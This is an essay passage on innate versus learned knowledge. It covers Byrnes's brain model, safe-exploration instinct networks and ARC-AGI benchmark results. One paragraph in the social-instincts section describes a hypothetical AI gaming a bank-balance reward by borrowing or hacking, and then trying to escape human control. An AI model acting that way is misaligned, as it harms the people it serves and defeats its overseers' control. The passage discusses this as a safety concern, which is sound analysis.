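His answer is that a crude detector can train a better one. *Symbol grounding and human social instincts* illustrates this with imprinting in geese:

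1. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a detector in the gosling's midbrain responds to anything roughly like a mother. Boots and boxes can set it off.
2. Each time it responds, it sends a training signal to a predictor, a group of neurons that receives input from the learning subsystem. The predictor adjusts its connections so that the same sight will produce a strong output next time.
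3. When this period ends, the training signal stops and the predictor no longer changes.
4. From then on, a fixed circuit rewards the gosling for being near whatever produces a strong output.

The genes only have to connect the detector to the predictor and the predictor to the reward circuit, without specifying what the mother looks like or which neurons will represent her. Byrnes offers this as a plausible sketch and says he has not read the literature on imprinting deeply.

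The predictor learns by correcting its errors. In a simple version, each of its connections changes according to

new weight = old weight + rate × (signal − prediction) × input

Suppose one input is 1 when the mother is in view and another is 1 when grass is in view. Both weights start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the prediction is the sum of each weight times its input. The gosling sees its mother standing on grass. The signal is 1 and the prediction is 0, so both weights rise to 0.5. Then it sees grass alone. The prediction is 0.5 but the signal is 0, so the weight for grass falls to 0.25, while the weight for the mother stays at 0.5. If these two views keep alternating, the weights approach 1 for the mother and 0 for grass.

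A predictor can also respond to things the crude detector would miss. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes gives the example of fear of spiders. A brainstem circuit might detect only something small and skittering, but the predictor can learn to respond to a web, or to someone saying there is a spider behind you.

In a discussion that Byrnes copied into the comments, a critic objected that the fear should also attach to anything else present, such as a person standing nearby. Byrnes replied that seeing a spider forces attention onto it, so the brain is mostly occupied with the spider when it learns. Error correction would also help, as it did with the grass, but only if the person later appeared without a spider, so after a single fright the explanation depends on attention alone.

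Social feelings are harder to explain, since a crude detector can respond to a face but can't detect what the person feels. Byrnes suggests that the brain uses predictors trained on a person's own feelings. A predictor that has learned to trigger a cringe at "my stomach is getting punched" will respond weakly to "his stomach is getting punched", because the two thoughts share some neurons. A fixed circuit could use this weak response as a sign of what the other person feels and reward or punish accordingly. Depending on the circuit, the result could be compassion, envy or spite.

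Byrnes is much less confident about particular social instincts than about the crude detectors and predictors. He also concedes that if the grounding problem had no solution, it might be right to reject his model. The abstract of the May 2026 version still presents the work as a sketch.

### Evidence from cells, songbirds and newborns

If the steering subsystem contains many specialised circuits while the learning subsystem repeats a few general ones, the steering subsystem should have more kinds of cell. Marblestone cites a mouse study that found this pattern, *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023). The researchers sorted about 4.4 million cell nuclei by which genes were active in them and found nearly 5,000 cell types. The midbrain had the greatest diversity, followed by the hypothalamus and two parts of the brainstem, the pons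 and medulla.

In a second atlas, *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) also found more types of neuron in the lower part of the mouse brain, but those types closely resembled one another. The upper part, which includes the cortex, had fewer types that differed much more. The steering regions therefore look more complicated when one counts types, but not when one measures how much the types differ.

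There is also some human evidence. *Schizophrenia-associated changes in neuronal subpopulations in the human midbrain* cites an atlas in which an unusually varied group of neurons was most common in the midbrain, thalamus and hindbrain, and least common in the region that includes the cortex. The thalamus fits the model less well, because Byrnes thinks it mainly serves the cortex.

The cell counts are consistent with Byrnes's model but don't test it very directly. The hypothalamus and brainstem also control breathing, temperature and hormones, which could require many cell types even if these regions sent the cortex no teaching signals.

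Songbirds provide better evidence of an internal teaching signal. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Marblestone describes how neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, respond to whether a note is closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. The reward therefore depends on a comparison inside the bird's brain and on whether the bird is practising or performing. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so a brain can have more than one teaching signal.

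Byrnes's argument that the cortex starts without useful knowledge has other support. Some researchers have concluded that the brainstem and nearby regions control most of what newborns do, and that the cortex takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. The cortex also has a broadly similar structure throughout, even though different areas handle vision, movement and language. We would expect this if all the areas used the same learning method on different inputs.

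Another argument is that several parts of the brain seem to mix their inputs randomly at small scale. In one such part of the fruit fly brain, connections differ even between genetically identical flies. If the mixing is random, no inherited rule could assign meanings to the outputs, so the next group of neurons would have to learn to use them. This argument is persuasive for the cerebellum, where 50 billion tiny neurons do the mixing. It applies to less of the cortex, because not every area there has such neurons.

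### The case for innate content in the cortex

Byrnes expects opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who think the mind consists largely of inherited, specialised parts. He also expects it from Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model the mind with structured probabilistic programs. The disagreement affects how systems are designed. EMPA and ADEPT, both of which Tenenbaum worked on, have concepts such as object and contact built into the system that plans or predicts, whereas Byrnes would leave most such concepts to learning.

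Nativists can cite the chicks' stubborn expectation that hidden objects stay put. On Byrnes's view, that expectation must either come from a fixed circuit outside the learning subsystem or have been learned before hatching. Both are possible, but the model becomes difficult to refute if every example of early knowledge that a critic offers can be assigned either to the brainstem or to learning before birth. Byrnes acknowledges that it is hard to establish which part of a newborn's brain controls a behaviour, and that learning could begin in the womb.

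His definition of learning from scratch also leaves room for much innate structure. He says the cortex would still qualify if it had 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places. One could be so well suited to objects that it began tracking them after a few seconds of visual input. Such an algorithm would come very close to meeting Spelke's working definition of an innate system.

Byrnes says he is confident mainly because he has assumed the model for years and found that it led to good explanations of many facts. This is a reason to take the model seriously, but Byrnes is judging the explanations himself. The division of labour between a learner and its teaching signals is better supported than the claim that the whole cortex starts out useless. A designer can use that division even if the cortex turns out to contain some innate knowledge.

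### Social instincts as a design target

Byrnes studies the brain because he expects someone to build AI that learns continually in a similar way. He guesses that superintelligent AI of this kind is 5 to 25 years away, though he says it could easily be sooner or later. Such a system would need a steering subsystem, and he divides the drives that programmers might put in it into three groups:

- **Drives needed for intelligence.** These probably include curiosity, and perhaps a tendency to pay attention to people and language. Curiosity alone might leave a machine studying the shapes of clouds forever.
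- **Other human drives.** These include hunger and fear, and also the social instincts behind sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness.
- **Drives that no animal has.** A programmer could reward a machine for increasing a bank balance, for example.

He expects developers to include the first group because nothing works without it, and to add drives from the third because they are easy to write and produce useful results. He thinks developers will neglect social instincts because nobody knows how to program them and a machine can be highly capable without them. He points to people with psychopathic traits who understand ethics and can carry out elaborate plans but feel little motivation to behave ethically.

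The bank balance example shows how such a drive could go wrong. At first the machine can raise the balance only by doing useful work, so the reward seems good. A more capable machine might find that it can also raise the balance by borrowing money or breaking into the bank's website. Its learning would still have worked, because these actions do raise the balance. Byrnes argues that a sufficiently capable machine with this drive might also try to escape human control, since people could stop it from earning more.

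The agents in the chick's chamber learned from their reward to approach an object, but not to recognise it against a new background. This was a harmless example of a reward that did not capture what the researchers wanted.

A better reward, such as "be helpful", is hard to write because it refers to a concept that the machine will form for itself, somewhere among a huge number of unlabelled connections. Shame is hard to explain for the same reason. Researchers might find the concept by studying the connections, but Byrnes warns against relying on this because there could be millions of concepts to examine, they would keep changing as the machine learned, and a developer who stopped to check them might lose to one who did not.

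He therefore wants neuroscientists to work out how human social instincts solve the problem, so that programmers could write an equivalent. The programmers would have to choose which instincts to copy, because the same kinds of circuit may produce spite and status-seeking. A full understanding would not guarantee success either. Marblestone cautions that what steers a human brain might not steer a superintelligence.

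Jeff Hawkins also divides the brain in two and wants to build machines modelled on the cortex, but he is much less worried. He argues that the cortex has no goals of its own and that dangerous motives come from older parts of the brain. Byrnes accepts most of this but replies that a cortex alone would do nothing, so developers will have to add some source of goals. This is a good reply because the dispute is about whether the complete machine would be safe.

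How much the proposal matters depends partly on what kind of AI people build. Byrnes does not expect language models to lead to general intelligence. Marblestone writes that if this is wrong, Byrnes's model has little relevance to AI safety. That may be true of the detailed neuroscience, but a badly chosen reward can cause problems in any system that learns from reward, including a language model.

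### Instincts for safe exploration

A fixed reflex can also protect a machine while it learns. Reinforcement learning agents usually explore by adding random noise to their actions, which is harmless in a video game but could be disastrous in a factory. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, Grbic and Risi (2020) gave an agent two networks. A policy network learns during the agent's life, while an instinct network stays fixed and can override the policy network. An outer search modelled on evolution sets the instinct network's weights and the policy network's starting weights.

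For each direction of movement, the agent's action is

action = s × policy + (1 − s) × instinct

where the instinct network chooses both its own action and s, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the policy network proposes a step of 0.08 towards a danger zone, and the instinct network proposes −0.06, a step away from it, with s = 0.2. The agent moves 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.8 × (−0.06) = −0.032, so it backs away. If s were 1, the instinct network would have no influence.

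The task took place on a flat surface with four danger zones and four possible goals. The agent started in the middle and could not see which goal was correct, so it had to learn this from a reward that rose as it came closer. It lost 10 points for each step in a danger zone. Each generation of the search had 480 candidates, which tried to learn all four goals. The best 10% became parents and passed on their starting weights but nothing they had learned.

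In the final test, agents explored for about 4,000 steps and then updated their policy once. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions. A distance score closer to zero is better, and an agent that stood still for its 20 steps would score about −12.7.

| Agent | Distance score | Steps in danger zones |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy and instinct | −3.9 | 0.05 |
| Policy evolved without an instinct | −11.3 | 0.03 |
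| Ordinary reinforcement learning from random weights | −13.3 | 75.9 |
| Evolved policy, instinct removed afterwards | −8.2 | 8.6 |
| Evolved instinct, random policy | −13.7 | 33.4 |

The instinct network let evolved agents learn to reach the goals while staying safe, mostly by redirecting the policy network's actions rather than cancelling them. Agents that evolved without an instinct network entered the danger zones just as rarely, but their scores varied widely and were on average little better than they would have been from standing still.

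Grbic and Risi write that the instinct can steer a random policy away from danger by itself, yet the last row shows that this agent still spent an average of 33.4 steps in the zones. That is less than half the figure for ordinary reinforcement learning, but far from safe. The two evolved networks worked well only together.

The danger zones also stayed in the same places for every goal, and both networks received the agent's exact position. The instinct network could therefore have learned where these particular zones were instead of how to recognise danger. Testing it with the zones moved would have shown which it had learned. The search was not safe either, because candidates had to enter the zones before it could select against doing so. With 2,000 exploration steps per goal, each generation took 480 × 4 × 2,000 = 3.84 million steps, which is practical only in simulation.

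A follow-up, *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (2021), addresses the amount of computation needed to run one learning loop inside another. It proposes training an instinct network in advance and reusing it unchanged while a new policy network learns each task. The designers still have to decide how cautious to make the instinct network, because one that blocks too many actions would also stop the agent from learning.

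## Puzzles that assume only what infants know

When one system starts with more knowledge than another, it is hard to tell which learns better. EMPA needed far less play than a deep learning network, for example, but it started with a vocabulary of objects and collisions. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a test to make such comparisons fairer. Its puzzles are meant to require only core knowledge, so that people and machines can start with the same knowledge.

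### Buying skill with knowledge or data

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because developers can raise skill without making the system more intelligent. They can write in knowledge of the task, as the programmers of early chess champions did, or add training data. In the paper's extreme example, a program stores a huge number of situations with the right action for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited data, it could master any video game while hardly generalising.

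OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players of the video game Dota 2. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. The full definition is long, but he summarises what each task contributes as

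(skill × generalisation) / (priors + experience)

Generalisation here means how far the task goes beyond what the learner and its developer have already met. A learner's efficiency is this generalisation divided by all the information about the task that the learner has used, whether built in or learned. Suppose two learners reach the same skill on the same task, and each starts with 10 units of relevant information. If one needs 10 more units from experience and the other needs 990, the totals are 20 and 1,000, so the first is 50 times as efficient. Building most of the 990 units into the second learner would not make it more efficient, because the total would still be 1,000.

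The formula penalises innate and learned information equally, so it favours neither nativists nor empiricists. But Chollet concedes that fully measuring a system's prior knowledge is impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, and listing the priors that a test assumes. For a comparison with people, he thinks the list should match what people are born with. His list, which he takes from Spelke's work, covers objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry.

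He does not count innate strategies for learning as priors that the test must control for, because they are part of what it should measure. He also admits that the boundary between such strategies and innate knowledge is subjective. Convolution, for instance, could count as a good way to learn from images or as a piece of knowledge about space, and whether a comparison is fair would depend on which it is.

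### One puzzle and the knowledge it needs

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now known as ARC-AGI-1), has 1,000 puzzles, 200 of which he kept private. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured input and output grids, followed by a new input. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the missing output, with every square correct, in at most three attempts. The puzzles contain no words, arrows or pictures of familiar things, because people have to learn what those mean.

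In one puzzle, the input grid contains a red shape and a blue shape some distance apart. In the output, the red shape has moved towards the blue one until they touch. Suppose the red shape moves four squares right in the first pair of grids and three squares down in the second. The rules "move four squares right" and "move until you touch blue" both fit the first pair, but only the latter fits the second.

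To find that rule, a solver has to treat the red squares as one object, recognise it in both grids and understand that contact stops it. These are all object priors in Chollet's terms. The solver also needs directions and straight lines, which belong to geometry. Seeing the red shape as trying to reach the blue one may help, although Chollet suspects that the idea of goals is useful for his puzzles but not strictly necessary. This puzzle doesn't involve numbers, but another requires the solver to count several kinds of shape and pick the most common.

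The list describes what the puzzles require, but people bring more to them than that. Infants cannot take the test, and adults have years of experience with patterns, diagrams and other puzzles. Chollet acknowledges that psychologists have not settled which priors are innate and that his puzzles may not capture them well. The test is fairer than chess, but it does not really put everyone at the same starting point.

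### Searching a hand-written language

Chollet argued that general AI systems should have core knowledge hard-coded, and he sketched how this could work for his puzzles:

1. Write a small programming language with operations for the priors, such as finding objects, counting them, reflecting them or moving them until they touch.
2. Generate many programs in this language and keep those that turn every example input into its output.
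3. Rank these programs, for example by how simple they are.
4. Run the best three on the new input.

The language plays the same role for these puzzles as EMPA's vocabulary did for its games. The search is difficult because the number of possible programs grows quickly with their length. With 50 operations, there are 125,000 three-step programs and more than 300 million five-step programs.

A recent example is AlexNot, which Case and Danger describe in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) as a test of how far a system can get without neural networks. It improves its programs by evolutionary search, guided by pattern-matchers based on core knowledge. AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder 2025 version of the test, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won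 the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. The winning system had scored 24% by itself, though on a different set of puzzles.

### Small networks that see only the puzzles

CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu introduced in 2025, has no language of object operations and no pretraining. For each puzzle, it starts a small network from random weights and trains it on that puzzle alone to find the shortest description that reproduces the given grids. The network then uses that description to fill in the missing grid. Liao and Gu built in symmetries, so that swapping colours or rotating the grids changes the answer in the same way. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs competitions on Chollet's puzzles, reports scores of 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1, depending on the set of puzzles, and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

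Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, from the same year, has about seven million weights. It keeps a draft answer and a set of internal notes, and uses the same small network to revise both. It revises the notes several times before each revision of the draft. It scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It trained on roughly a thousand altered copies of each puzzle, with colours swapped or grids turned, so part of its knowledge of symmetry came from this augmentation.

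An ordinary small transformer can do about as well. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training one from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde notes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, so a network could learn some of the priors from the test itself.

These systems come closest to allowing a comparison at equal experience. On ARC-AGI-2, the three networks scored between 4% and 8%, while AlexNot, with its hand-written core knowledge, scored 13.33%. That suggests a modest benefit from built-in structure, but the systems were not all tested on the same puzzles. AlexNot's designers could also have drawn on their own experience of the public puzzles when they wrote the pattern-matchers. Chollet wanted the final test to use puzzles that developers had never seen,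 to exclude this kind of help.

Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a newer network did much better, scoring 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard with 76 million weights trained from scratch. He does not say what data it was trained on, and training data makes a large difference on these puzzles. Developers can write programs that generate thousands of new puzzles, and according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples to reach 24%.

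### Large pretrained models

The highest scores come from language models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2. It uses an open Chinese model with 176 billion weights, which Frieder compressed to fit on limited hardware. Several copies of the model work separately, each writing programs and testing them on the example grids. Another copy then inspects their solutions and revises the answers.

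This is still a search over programs, as Chollet proposed, but the model writes the programs itself, using what it learned from text and code. Nobody has to write a special language of object operations first. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than to any single component.

Scores have risen quickly. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best result on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. On ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. In the competition, where systems must run offline on limited hardware, the best private score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, according to Faisal.

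### Games without instructions

Fixed puzzles had become too easy to prepare for, which was one reason for the next version. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that even carefully made puzzle sets become vulnerable as developers aim more training data at them. The new test, which opened in March 2026, consists of games. At each step the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions, but no rules, goal or list of objects. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people took when they first played the game. A system gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

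ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups for testing models. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. In the other, an adapter made for the provider's models also preserves their earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The table shows scores on games that are not public.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
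| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

(The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Faisal's account of the December results gives 81.2%.)

Better memory explains much of the difference between the setups. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6's score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with these settings. Neither setting gives the model any information about objects. A low score on the standard setup can therefore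 come from forgetting what happened earlier in the game, even if the model can work out the rules.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) made language models describe each screen in terms of objects, variables and relations, write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and plan with it. This is close to how EMPA plays, although the researchers supplied the procedure and left the model to choose the objects and rules. With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this procedure and 95.35% with it.

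Other things besides the added structure contributed to that very large improvement. The procedure also involves keeping good records, and record-keeping alone helped in OpenAI's experiment. Zeng and colleagues also used a higher reasoning setting to rerun games with scores below 80, and kept the better result. The advantage of imposing the procedure by hand may not have lasted long. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on the hidden games with only the memory adapter. ARC Prize found that the model wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves.

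### Experience that the scores leave out

In 2019, Chollet thought that writing core knowledge into a language for reasoning was critical to progress towards general AI, though he called his claims about the test highly speculative. General pretrained models have now solved nearly all of his puzzles without core knowledge written in this way. This is strong evidence against the view that designers must build in core knowledge by hand, and it is what we would expect from Sutton's bitter lesson.

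Marcus sees the same result as support for his side. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he calls it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product creates and uses symbolic models of the world, which he had advocated for nearly a decade. He has a point about symbols, since the model seems to reason better about a new game when it writes down explicit rules. But nobody gave GPT-6 Astra those rules or its shorthand before training, so its success is evidence that structured representations are useful but doesn't show that they have to be innate. Marcus adds that the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

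Neither reading shows whether innate structure saves data. GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which is impressive by the test's own measure, but that measure counts only actions taken inside a game. Chollet's formula also includes the learner's relevant prior knowledge and experience, which is enormous for a pretrained model. Even the older Llama 3 was trained on about 250,000 tokens for every word a child hears by age five, using the highest estimate of words heard.

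Most of that text has nothing to do with coloured grids, and nobody knows how much of it helps. Some of it may be about the puzzles themselves, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns that models can overfit to the puzzles through what they already know about them. Keeping games hidden prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the model still has what it learned from thousands of other games, programs and explanations.

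As in the EMPA experiments, the human players had a lifetime of experience, so the test compares two experienced players whose histories differ greatly in size and kind. To find out whether core knowledge reduces the data a system needs, researchers would need to give the priors to only one of two otherwise similar systems, train both on the same small amount of experience, and test both on puzzles their developers had never seen. The comparison between AlexNot and the small networks comes closest to this, but those systems differ in almost everything else, and all of them solved only a small fraction of ARC-AGI-2.
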